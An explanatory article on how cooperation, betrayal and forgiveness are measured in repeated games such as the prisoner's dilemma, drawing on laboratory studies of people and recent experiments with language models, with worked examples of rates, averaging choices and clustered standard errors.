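# Measuring cooperation and welfare in repeated games between agents

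## Repeated games and the records they leave

In a repeated game, the same agents face the same choice many times and can react to what the others did earlier. Economists and biologists use it as a simple model of lasting relationships, such as those between two shops that set prices every week or neighbours who share a well. The agents can be people in a laboratory, short computer programs, or learning systems such as language models. Most studies reduce the resulting list of moves and payoffs to two numbers: how often the agents cooperated and how much they earned on average.

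Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the best-known game of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play it a hundred times in a row. The two often cooperated, although in any single play each would have earned more by refusing to. Albert Tucker later added a story about two prisoners and named the game the prisoner's dilemma.

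### The stage games

The stage game is the single game that the players repeat. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns R, the reward, and if both defect, each earns P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A common choice of values, in that order, is 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which tested language models on 38 different games, lists these values as its canonical version.

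| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| Player defects | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

In the table, defecting earns a player 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 point more if the other defects. So a player who cares only about this one round defects whatever the other does. Two such players get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

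Researchers who repeat the game usually add the condition that 2R exceeds T + S. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns defecting than by cooperating steadily. With the values above, players who take turns get 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 they would get by cooperating. The "harsh" prisoner's dilemma in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* doesn't meet this condition. It raises T to 7 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, so players who take turns average 3.5 a round while steady cooperators still earn 3. In the "medium" version, T is 6 and both approaches average 3. A player who defects half the time in the harsh game may therefore be following the arrangement that gives the two players their highest joint payoff.

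The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. *The Memory Curse* (2026) gave language models a version in which each of three players has 1 point and either contributes it to a common pool or keeps it. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. A contributed point returns only half a point to its owner, while the group gains half a point. If everybody contributes, each player ends with 1.5, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. If two contribute and one does not, the free-rider ends with 2 and the contributors with 1 each. Economists describe such games by their marginal per capita return, the share of a contributed point that returns to each player, which is 0.5 here.

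In the classic trust game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to send, the experimenter multiplies that amount (typically by three), and the second player then decides how much to send back. Researchers read the first move as trust and the second as trustworthiness. Some recent work on language models uses the same name for a different game. In the "Trust Game" of *The Memory Curse*, two players choose simultaneously between cooperation and defection, much as in the prisoner's dilemma. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) likewise describes play in its Trust Game by how often a model cooperates or defects. A "trust" result from either paper should not be treated as measuring the same thing as one from a send-and-return experiment.

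### Rounds, matches and the last round

A round is one play of the stage game, and a match is one complete run of rounds between the same players. Economists often call a match a "supergame". People need practice before their behaviour settles, so in a typical experiment each person plays many matches, with a new partner each time.

A match can have a fixed or random length, and a fixed length can discourage cooperation. Suppose two players know that round 10 is the last. Nothing they do in round 10 can be rewarded or punished later, so each defects. Both can foresee this in round 9, so cooperating then earns no later reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Under this reasoning, called backward induction, players who care only about their own payoffs and expect the same of each other defect in every round. People do not follow it exactly, but they do respond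 to a known ending. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, cite a pooled analysis in which cooperation in the last round of fixed-length games always dropped close to zero.

When a match has a random length, the players never know in advance that a round is the last. After each round, the match continues with probability δ, called the continuation probability, and otherwise stops. The expected number of rounds is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). *Interactive Benchmarks* varied δ from 0.70 to 0.95, which gives expected lengths from 3.3 to 20 rounds. Actual lengths vary widely. At δ = 0.9, matches average ten rounds, but one in ten ends after the first round and about a third run past the tenth.

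Laboratory subjects seem to understand how random endings work. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, ran matches with random endings alongside matches of fixed length and asked subjects how many rounds they expected. Their average guesses were 1.96 for δ = 1/2 and 3.81 for δ = 3/4, where the correct answers are 2 and 4. They cooperated significantly more under random endings than in fixed-length matches of the same expected length. A later comparison using public goods games, which Dal Bó and Fréchette also report, found no higher contributions under random endings, but contributions fell more steeply from the first round to the last when the length was fixed.

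The same record of moves can mean different things depending on what the players know about when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played fifteen rounds with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and maintained cooperation rates of 0.89 to 0.95 to the end. The first version of the paper used backward induction as its benchmark and scored this cooperation as a departure from the equilibrium of a game with a known last round, but the models had not been told when the game would stop. Steady conditional cooperation can be equilibrium behaviour for players in that position. The second version withdraws the benchmark and reports the cooperation only as observed behaviour.

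Some designs also make it unclear which rounds count. In one that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, subjects play in blocks of several rounds, learn only after each block whether the match ended during it, and are paid only for rounds up to the ending. This gives the researcher more behaviour to study, but the record then includes unpaid rounds, so anyone reporting an average over such a match has to state which rounds it includes.

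### Strategies

A strategy is a complete plan for a match that specifies what a player does in the first round and after every possible history. Dal Bó and Fréchette do not think people form such plans and then carry them out. Researchers use the plans to describe how a move depends on earlier ones.

Two of the standard strategies, always cooperate and always defect, ignore history. Tit-for-tat, which became famous when it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suspicious tit-for-tat differs only in opening with a defection. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Theorists like to work with it because permanent defection is the harshest punishment a player can threaten.

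A player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates in the first round, then repeats their last move if it earned one of the two high payoffs (5 or 3) and switches if it earned one of the two low ones (1 or 0). The player therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different ones.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, found that this rule, which they also call Pavlov, did better than tit-for-tat in evolutionary simulations because it repairs occasional mistakes and exploits players who cooperate unconditionally. Suppose two win-stay, lose-shift players are cooperating and one defects by accident. Their moves now differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both return to cooperation. After the same accident, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each retaliating for the other's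 last defection, until another accident breaks the cycle. When a win-stay, lose-shift player accidentally defects against someone who always cooperates, it earns 5, which counts as a win, so the player keeps defecting.

### What theory leaves open

Knowing the payoffs and the continuation probability is usually not enough to predict the average payoff. If the players are patient enough, many different average payoffs can be equilibrium outcomes of the same repeated game. This follows from a family of results called the folk theorem, so named because the first version was common knowledge among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone had published it. An average qualifies if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes can produce it and if it gives every player more than that player could secure alone.

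Grim trigger shows how the prospect of future rounds can sustain cooperation. Suppose a player has payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, its partner uses grim trigger, and each round is followed by another with probability δ. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an expected 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating therefore earns more at δ = 0.9, by 30 to 14, but less at δ = 0.25, by 4 to about 5.3. The two are equal at δ = (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here. A higher chance of another round has the same effect as greater patience, since a player who expects the match to end soon has little reason to care about later rounds.

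So at δ = 0.9 two grim trigger players are in equilibrium with 3 points each per round. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at 1 point each, since neither can gain by cooperating alone. Unequal outcomes can be equilibria too when δ is high enough. For example, the players might alternate between a round of mutual cooperation and a round in which only the second player cooperates, with permanent defection if either departs from the pattern. The first player averages 4 and the second 1.5, but the second still has reason to keep to the pattern, because departing from it would bring only 1 in every later round. No equilibrium can give a player an average of 0, because that player could get at least 1 per round by always defecting.

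Laboratory evidence fits this picture of a wide range with a lower limit. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. By the seventh match, 14 per cent of first-round choices were cooperative in games where mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, and 49 per cent in games where it can. Rates in the second group varied widely, from very low in some games to very high in others. (About two thirds of the choices come from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote, but they report that the main results also hold in other people's data.) In their own earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience wherever it could not be an equilibrium. Theory can therefore rule out some averages in advance, but finding out which of the remaining ones occurred requires a record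 of what the players did.

### The record and its two summaries

A usable record includes each player's move, opponent and payoff in every round. *The Memory Curse* keeps one short entry per round with the round number, the player's own move, the other player's move and the resulting points. These entries also served as the players' memory, since each model saw its most recent rounds, from none to 80 depending on the condition. A careful record also includes the match each round belongs to, the match's continuation probability or fixed length, and what the players knew about that.

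Researchers usually compute the cooperation rate and the mean payoff from such a table. The cooperation rate is the share of all recorded choices that are the cooperative action. The mean payoff is an agent's total payoff divided by the number of rounds it played. To compare games with different payoffs, researchers often rescale it so that 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what everyone gets if all cooperate. *Interactive Benchmarks* reports both a cooperation rate and an average score per round, on the grounds that payoff alone gives an incomplete description of behaviour because no single strategy is best against every opponent.

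Both summaries leave out the order of the moves, and the cooperation rate also leaves out who made them. Four invented records illustrate this. Each covers a ten-round match between players A and B, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Record | A's moves, rounds 1 to 10 | B's moves, rounds 1 to 10 | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | C D C D C D C D C D | D C D C D C D C D C | 25 | 25 |
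| Collapse | C C C C C D D D D D | C C C C C D D D D D | 20 | 20 |
| Recovery | D D D D D C C C C C | D D D D D C C C C C | 20 | 20 |
| Exploitation | C C C C C C C C C C | D D D D D D D D D D | 0 | 50 |

Alternation occurs when A uses tit-for-tat and B uses suspicious tit-for-tat. A opens by cooperating and B by defecting, then each copies the other's previous move, so they swap roles every round until the match ends. In Collapse, both players cooperate for five rounds and then defect for five. Recovery reverses that order. No pairing of the strategies above produces Collapse or Recovery, which require both players to switch in the same round, as people sometimes do when they have talked or when both expect the same ending. In Exploitation, one player always cooperates and the other always defects. Each of the four matches contains twenty choices, ten of them cooperative, so each has a cooperation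 rate of 50 per cent.

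## How a cooperation rate is computed

Other rates computed from the same moves can distinguish the four invented matches. In the formulas for these rates, c(i, t) is 1 if player i cooperates in round t and 0 if they defect, n is the number of players, T is the number of rounds, and Σ denotes a sum.

| Rate | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own rate | Σ c(i, t) over all rounds, divided by T | How often did this player cooperate? |
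| Cooperation rate (pooled) | Σ c(i, t) over all players and rounds, divided by n × T | What share of all choices was cooperative? |
| Mutual cooperation rate | Number of rounds in which every c(i, t) is 1, divided by T | How often did everybody cooperate at once? |
| Rate in round t | Σ c(i, t) over all players, divided by n | How did cooperation change during the match? |
| First-round rate | Rate in round 1 | What do players do before seeing a partner's move? |
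| Last-round rate | Rate in round T | Did cooperation last until the end? |

Applied to the four records, in per cent, the formulas give:

| Record | A's own rate | B's own rate | Mutual cooperation | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Collapse | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Recovery | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Exploitation | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

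Only the first-round and last-round rates distinguish Collapse from Recovery. In each round of both Alternation and Exploitation, exactly one player cooperates, so distinguishing these two matches requires a separate rate for each player.

The pooled rate limits the mutual cooperation rate but does not determine it. With two players and a pooled rate p, mutual cooperation can be as high as p, if the players always defect in the same rounds, and as low as 2p − 1 (or zero, where that is negative), if they never do. A pooled rate of 90 per cent therefore means mutual cooperation in at least 80 per cent of rounds, while at 50 per cent there may be none. The gap between the two rates can be wider in larger groups. In a three-player public goods game, two steady contributors and one free-rider have a pooled rate of 67 per cent but never reach mutual cooperation.

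Some studies plot a running rate, the share of cooperative choices from round 1 up to the current round. This rate reacts slowly to change. In Collapse, the rate in round 6 is zero, but the running rate is still 83 per cent and falls to 50 per cent only in round 10.

### The order of averaging

Most studies cover many matches, and the cooperation rate can depend on how the matches are combined. Suppose the players cooperate in every round of a 2-round match and never in an 18-round match. Pooling the rounds gives 2 cooperative rounds out of 20, or 10 per cent. Averaging the rates of the two matches gives (100 + 0)/2, or 50 per cent.

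Both figures are correct. The first is the chance that a randomly chosen round is cooperative, so it suits questions about total cooperation. The second is the average over matches, so it suits questions about how a typical pair behaves. A researcher could also average by player, which gives each person or program equal weight however many rounds they played.

The choice between counting first rounds and counting all rounds matters most when behaviour and match length are related. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), 100 students each played 24 matches against a computer program that they knew used grim trigger. The payoffs made it best to cooperate throughout when the continuation probability was above 0.5 and to defect throughout when it was below. The probability was above 0.5 in eight of the 24 matches, so a perfect player would cooperate in 33 per cent of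 first rounds. But those eight matches tended to last longer and contained 26 of the 48 rounds, so a perfect player would cooperate in 54 per cent of all rounds. (The paper's introduction gives 56 per cent, but its own counts give 54.) The students cooperated in 48 per cent of first rounds, which is more than a perfect player would, and in 50 per cent of all rounds, which is slightly less.

A curve of round-by-round rates has a similar problem, since only the longer matches contribute to its later points. In the same experiment, every match that reached a fourth round had a continuation probability of 0.67 or 0.7, the conditions that favour cooperation, so the mix of matches alone would push the curve upwards. When Duffy and colleagues controlled for the continuation probability, they found that cooperation fell significantly with the round number. They suspect that some students were trying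 to guess the final round and defect in it. Plotting a separate curve for each continuation probability avoids the distortion.

### Games with more than two actions

In many games, such as the traveler's dilemma, a player chooses an amount, and the researcher has to decide which amounts count as cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of arrangements that might help language models cooperate, uses a version in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower price, and the player who named the higher price pays $2 to the other. If both name $5, each earns $5, but either could earn $6 by switching to $4. The other would then do better by naming $3, and this undercutting leads down to $2, where each earns $2.

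If two players both name $4 in every round, their cooperation rate is 0 per cent when only $5 counts as cooperation and 100 per cent when $4 counts too. A graded measure that scores $2 as zero and $5 as one, with the other prices spaced evenly between them, gives 67 per cent.

Something very close to this happened in *The Memory Curse*, which counts only the highest price as cooperation. When Llama-4-Scout reasoned before each move and was shown one past round, its cooperation rate was 0.4 per cent and its average payoff was 4.01, where full cooperation pays 5. If the payoffs are the ones above, as the reported range suggests, the two players' average payoff always equals the lower price, because the $2 transfer cancels out. An average of 4 with almost no $5 choices then means that both players chose $4 nearly every time. When the same model was shown two past rounds, its cooperation rate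 was 99.2 per cent, but its payoff was only 23 per cent higher, at 4.94. Under this cut-off, mild undercutting and a near-total breakdown can both produce a rate near zero. GPT-OSS-20B, when shown 80 past rounds, had a rate of 2.7 per cent but earned only 2.50.

In public goods games with variable contributions, the cooperation rate depends on what counts as cooperating. If three players each contribute half of their money, the average contribution is 50 per cent, but the cooperation rate is zero if cooperating means giving everything and 100 per cent if it means giving anything. The average is ambiguous too, since it would also be 50 per cent in a group where half the members give everything and half give nothing. The safest practice is to publish how often players chose each amount, next to whatever rate the study uses.

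The cooperative action can also differ between players. In Tewolde and colleagues' trust game, where both players move at once, cooperating means investing for the first player and sharing the returns for the second. A pooled rate of 50 per cent could occur when the first player always invests and the second never shares. Computing a separate rate for each role would reveal this.

### Why rounds are not independent observations

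A thousand independent choices, half of them cooperative, would give a cooperation rate with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A thousand rounds of a repeated game usually give a much less certain result, because players respond to earlier moves and one early defection can change every later round. If two grim trigger players meet and one defects by mistake in round 2, the next 98 rounds of defection provide no new information.

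Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. For matches of m rounds it is

1 + (m − 1)r,

where r is the correlation between choices in the same match. At r = 0, knowing one choice in a match is no help in predicting another, and at r = 1, every choice in a match is the same. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent choices that would carry about the same information.

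If a study follows one player in each of ten 100-round matches, and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 1,000 choices then carry about as much information as 1,000/50.5, or about 20, independent choices. At a cooperation rate of 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 22 points instead of 3. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 1,000 choices to the equivalent of 92.

Lengthening the matches would barely help. At r = 0.5, ten matches of 1,000 rounds are still equivalent to about 20 independent choices, because the equivalent number cannot exceed the number of matches divided by r. Splitting the original thousand rounds into 100 matches of ten rounds raises the equivalent number to about 180. Adding matches therefore improves an estimate of the cooperation rate far more than adding rounds does, although a study of how cooperation develops over time needs long matches.

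The formula is an approximation because it assumes that all pairs of rounds in a match are equally correlated, whereas neighbouring rounds are usually more alike than distant ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies the formula to families of similar test prompts, also warns that using the reduced sample size in a standard probability model is only a rough method.

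With the full record in hand, a researcher can measure the dependence directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for groups of related test questions, and the method carries over to rounds within matches. Write s(i, c) for the i-th choice in match c, s̄ for the overall rate and n for the total number of choices. The squared standard error is then

SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s(i, c) − s̄)(s(j, c) − s̄),

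where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all pairs of different choices i and j in the same match, counted in both orders. If choices in a match tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. For example, suppose that in five of the ten matches a player always cooperates, and in the other five always defects. The ordinary standard error is 1.6 percentage points, but the clustered one is 15.8, exactly what ten independent choices would give.

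Another method is to resample whole matches, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does for clusters of test results. The program draws ten matches at random from the ten in the data, allowing repeats, and computes their cooperation rate. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of these rates indicates the uncertainty. Resampling single rounds would break up the matches and make the result look too precise.

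Neither method can make up for having very few matches. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors. It says that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has an actual rate of 8 to 12 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated clustered data and recommends a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly.

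Language model studies often have long matches but few of them. *The Memory Curse* ran matches of up to 500 rounds but only three per setting. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B with 40 past rounds in view had an average cooperation rate of 34.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points across runs. One run of almost full cooperation and two of almost none would produce roughly these figures, so the average probably describes none of the three runs. In the condition where the models saw no history, however, nothing links the rounds, and the paper treats them as 500 separate one-shot games. Tewolde and colleagues also ran each combination of models, game and arrangement three times. They acknowledge that single combinations may not give statistically significant results and draw their conclusions from aggregates.

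### First rounds and experience in human data

Dal Bó and Fréchette base most of their survey on round 1 because rounds are not independent of each other and because random endings give matches different lengths, which makes comparisons over all rounds difficult. The 15 papers they pooled cover 32 treatments, each a different combination of payoffs and continuation probability.

To see how experience changes behaviour, they estimated the chance of a cooperative first move from the payoffs and the continuation probability, separately for the first, seventh and fifteenth match. They then applied the results to the game in Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan's 1978 experiment, one of the earliest with random endings. In that game, defecting gains a player half the difference between R and P, whatever the other player does.

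| Continuation probability | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the continuation probability. The difference it makes to their cooperation rate grows from about 13 percentage points in the first match to 61 by the fifteenth. Roth and Murnighan had earlier found a difference of only 17 points, and their subjects played just one match at each continuation probability. An average over all matches would hide the change, particularly at a continuation probability of 0.5, where the rate stays close to 50 per cent throughout.

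However, the last column covers fewer people than the first, because only 1,030 of the 2,415 subjects, from 14 of the 32 treatments, played a fifteenth match. In an appendix, Dal Bó and Fréchette repeat the calculation with other samples and weights. Each cell below gives the fitted first-round cooperation rates at continuation probabilities of 0.105 and 0.895.

| Data used | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
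|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 49% and 62% | 30% and 69% | 20% and 81% |
| Only sessions with at least 15 matches | 58% and 57% | 33% and 65% | 20% and 81% |
| One observation per treatment and paper | 49% and 61% | 30% and 66% | 32% and 75% |
| Only papers by other authors | 45% and 57% | 31% and 69% | 72% and 85% |

The general finding holds up well. When the sample is the same throughout, as in the second row, the continuation probability has no effect at first and a large one later. The exact figures are less certain. Giving every treatment in a paper the same weight, however many people took part, raises the lowest rate in the fifteenth match from 20 to 32 per cent. Excluding the surveyors' own papers raises it to 72 per cent, and the effect of the continuation probability then shrinks between the seventh and fifteenth matches. These last two results come from only 270 people in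 six treatments, so they are weak evidence against the general finding, but they show how much the 20 per cent figure depends on a few experiments.

Using first rounds removes the dependence within a match but not the dependence between matches. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though their current partner was usually new. People were also about 6 points more likely to open with cooperation after a match of 15 rounds than after one of five. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore cluster their standard errors by paper, which also allows for shared instructions and software. In the fifteenth match, the estimated effect of the continuation probability is 0.87, and clustering raises its standard error from about 0.10 to 0.29. Fifteen papers are far fewer than the 50 clusters that *GYROval*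 gives as a minimum.

A first-round rate also leaves out what happens later in the match. For games where mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette report 45 per cent cooperation in the first round of the seventh match and 38 per cent over all its rounds. These figures use one observation per treatment and paper. They also estimated how often both players cooperated in the last round, since mutual cooperation can be much less common than a fairly high cooperation rate suggests. A high continuation probability still made a clear difference to mutual cooperation in that round. Identifying the strategies that players used takes further modelling.

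### Overall and first-meeting cooperation in language models

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) measured both kinds of rate in a tournament. They were testing a theory that, in humans, repeated interaction and competition between groups together produce much more cooperation than either does alone. Six copies of one language model played the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves labelled "action a" and "action b" to avoid suggesting an answer. In the first condition, every copy played every other and tried to maximise its own score. In the second, two teams of three competed, and copies played only members of the other team. The third combined the two, so copies had both personal and team goals and played teammates as well as opponents. Each condition ran five times for each of three models.

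The overall rate is the share of cooperative choices over all rounds. The first-meeting rate is the share of matches in which an agent cooperated in the opening round, when the agents did not know whom they were playing. The table gives both rates as percentages, with the reported 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Condition | Overall rate | First-meeting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Repeated interaction | 22 (20–23) | 27 (20–34) |
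| Qwen3 | Group competition | 23 (20–25) | 26 (16–35) |
| Qwen3 | Combined | 32 (29–34) | 39 (31–47) |
| Phi-4 | Repeated interaction | 21 (18–24) | 29 (22–37) |
| Phi-4 | Group competition | 13 (11–16) | 29 (19–38) |
| Phi-4 | Combined | 43 (40–46) | 43 (35–51) |
| Cogito | Repeated interaction | 50 (48–53) | 61 (53–69) |
| Cogito | Group competition | 59 (56–62) | 71 (62–81) |
| Cogito | Combined | 55 (52–57) | 65 (58–73) |

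Measuring the first-move and overall cooperation rates separately was useful. Phi-4's first-move rate was 29 per cent in both of the first two conditions, but its overall rate was 21 per cent in one and 13 per cent in the other, so any effect of group competition on Phi-4 came after the first move. Qwen3 and Phi-4 had their highest rates on both measures in the combined condition, as the theory predicts, but Cogito cooperated most under group competition alone.

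The overall rates are hard to compare across conditions because they average over different sets of matches. Six of the 15 matches in the combined condition are between teammates, and the group competition condition has no such matches. Tonini and Galke attribute the combined condition's higher overall rate mainly to cooperation within teams. The first-meeting rate is less affected by this problem because the agents could not tell teammates from opponents when they made their first move. Agents could also leave a match after any round, so the overall rate gives more weight to the matches that both agents chose to continue.

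The paper calls the first-meeting rate "one-shot cooperation", which is misleading because an agent in the first round of a match that may continue has a reason to cooperate that it would not have in a single game. In the human data, changing only the continuation probability raised experienced players' first-round cooperation rate from about 20 to 81 per cent.

The intervals for the overall rates are much narrower than those for first meetings, because a tournament has many more rounds than matches. But the method, as Tonini and Galke describe it, does not account for dependence between rounds, so these intervals are probably too narrow. Even the first-meeting intervals are about as wide as 150 independent choices would give (15 matches, two players and five runs), although the choices were not fully independent because the agents carried plans from one match to the next. The safest unit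 of analysis is the whole tournament, and there are only five per model in each condition.

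## Reading trust, betrayal and forgiveness from the sequence of moves

A cooperation rate is how often a player cooperates, regardless of what the other player has just done. Trust, betrayal and forgiveness are ways of treating the other player, so measuring them requires conditional rates, which show how often a player cooperates or defects after a particular move by the other.

| Measure | Definition |
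|---|---|
| Trust, when both move at once | Share of matches in which the player cooperates in round 1 |
| Trust, in a send-and-return game | Amount sent, divided by the most the player could send |
| Betrayal rate | Share of defections among the player's moves right after the other cooperated |
| Forgiveness rate | Share of cooperative moves among the player's moves right after the other defected |
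| Retaliation rate | Share of defections among the player's moves right after the other defected |

The betrayal, forgiveness and retaliation rates start in round 2, because they depend on the other player's previous move. The retaliation rate is 100 per cent minus the forgiveness rate, so a study needs to report only one of them. Many papers write P(C|C) for the chance that a player cooperates after the other player cooperated, and P(C|D) for the chance after the other player defected. The betrayal rate is then 1 − P(C|C), and the forgiveness rate is P(C|D).

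Neither measure isolates trust. A player who opens with cooperation may expect the same in return, but may also be kind to everyone or willing to risk one round to find out what the partner is like. The two measures can also give conflicting results. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso scored Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at 0.59 on a trust index from 0 to 1, slightly above the average of 0.57 for six Anthropic models. But in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the Llama model cooperated 20 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's models averaged 55 per cent.

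### Betrayal and forgiveness in the four records

The four invented matches have the same cooperation rate but very different conditional rates.

| Record | Player | Betrayal rate | Forgiveness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | A | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Alternation | B | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Collapse | A and B alike | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Recovery | A and B alike | 0 of 4 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
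| Exploitation | A (always cooperates) | undefined | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Exploitation | B (always defects) | 9 of 9 (100%) | undefined |

In Alternation, each player copies the other's last move, so neither ever defects after the other cooperates or cooperates after the other defects. In Collapse, both players cooperate for five rounds, which gives each of them five chances to betray, and both defect at the fifth chance, in round 6. The 20 per cent betrayal rate therefore reflects one betrayal by each player and depends on when it happened. If they had cooperated for 50 rounds first, the same betrayal would give a rate of 2 per cent.

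In Exploitation, A never defects, so B has nothing to forgive and its forgiveness rate is undefined. A program that reports this rate as zero would make B look unforgiving, when the record contains no evidence either way.

A's forgiveness rate of 100 per cent is little evidence of forgiveness, because A would have scored the same by ignoring B's moves completely. Forgiving someone means treating them well again despite a wrong that could have been held against them, so evidence of it requires some contrast, such as a player who punishes some defections and lets others pass. "Unconditional cooperation" describes A better, though even that goes beyond the record, since B never cooperates and A's response to cooperation is unknown.

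### Defecting first and defecting back

The betrayal rate includes every defection that follows the other player's cooperation, even if the defector had not been cooperating. A narrower measure uses only rounds that follow mutual cooperation. In Collapse, both measures give 20 per cent. In Exploitation, B has a betrayal rate of 100 per cent but never breaks mutual cooperation, because the players never both cooperate in the same round.

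The broader measure can give a higher betrayal rate to the player who was betrayed first. Suppose A uses grim trigger and B cooperates in every round of a ten-round match except round 2. A then defects from round 3 to the end. A's betrayal rate is 7 of 8, or 88 per cent, and B's is 1 of 2, or 50 per cent, even though B defected first and A was punishing that defection. The narrower measure gives 0 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B, each based on a single round.

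*Interactive Benchmarks* uses the broader measure. Six language models played each other in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 2 points each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. Their betrayal rates varied considerably, though the paper shows them only in a bar chart without exact figures. Some models combined a very high cooperation rate with little betrayal, while others defected more opportunistically. Mean payoffs ranged from 1.65 for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 1.87 for Qwen3-max. Only Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini earned more than both grim trigger (1.81) and tit-for-tat (1.78), two simple programs.

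The paper also prints ten matches between Gemini-3-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2, which allow a check of the formula. In five of them, both models cooperated throughout. In each of the other five, DeepSeek defected in round 1 while Gemini cooperated. But the betrayal rate over all ten matches is 4 of 29, or 14 per cent, for Gemini and 3 of 30, or 10 per cent, for DeepSeek. The first match shows how this happens:

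| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | C | D | D | D | D |

DeepSeek's opening defection doesn't count as a betrayal, because no move came before it. Gemini retaliates in round 2, while DeepSeek switches to cooperation, and defects again in round 3. That makes Gemini's betrayal rate in this match 100 per cent and DeepSeek's 0 per cent.

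Neither model defected right after mutual cooperation in these ten matches, so the narrower measure is also the same for both. Each model also earned 70 points in total. Their first-round rates differed, at 100 per cent for Gemini and 50 per cent for DeepSeek. A betrayal rate is therefore best published with a first-round rate.

### Leniency and forgiveness

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of restraint after a defection. "Leniency" means not punishing a first defection, and "forgiveness" means trying to return to cooperation after punishment. A strategy can have either without the other.

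| | Can return to cooperation after punishing | Never returns |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes the first defection | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
| Lets a first defection pass | Tit-for-two-tats | Lenient grim trigger |

Tit-for-two-tats defects only when the other player has defected in both of the last two rounds. A lenient grim trigger cooperates until there have been two or three consecutive rounds with a defection by either player, then defects for the rest of the match.

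The usual forgiveness rate comes closer to measuring leniency. Theorists often call tit-for-tat forgiving because it goes back to cooperating as soon as the other player does. But it never cooperates right after a defection, so its forgiveness rate is always 0 per cent, the same as grim trigger's. The two strategies differ only from the next round on. If the other player defects only in round 4 of a ten-round match, tit-for-tat defects once, in round 5, while grim trigger defects from round 5 to the end. Their betrayal rates are 0 of 8 and 5 of 8.

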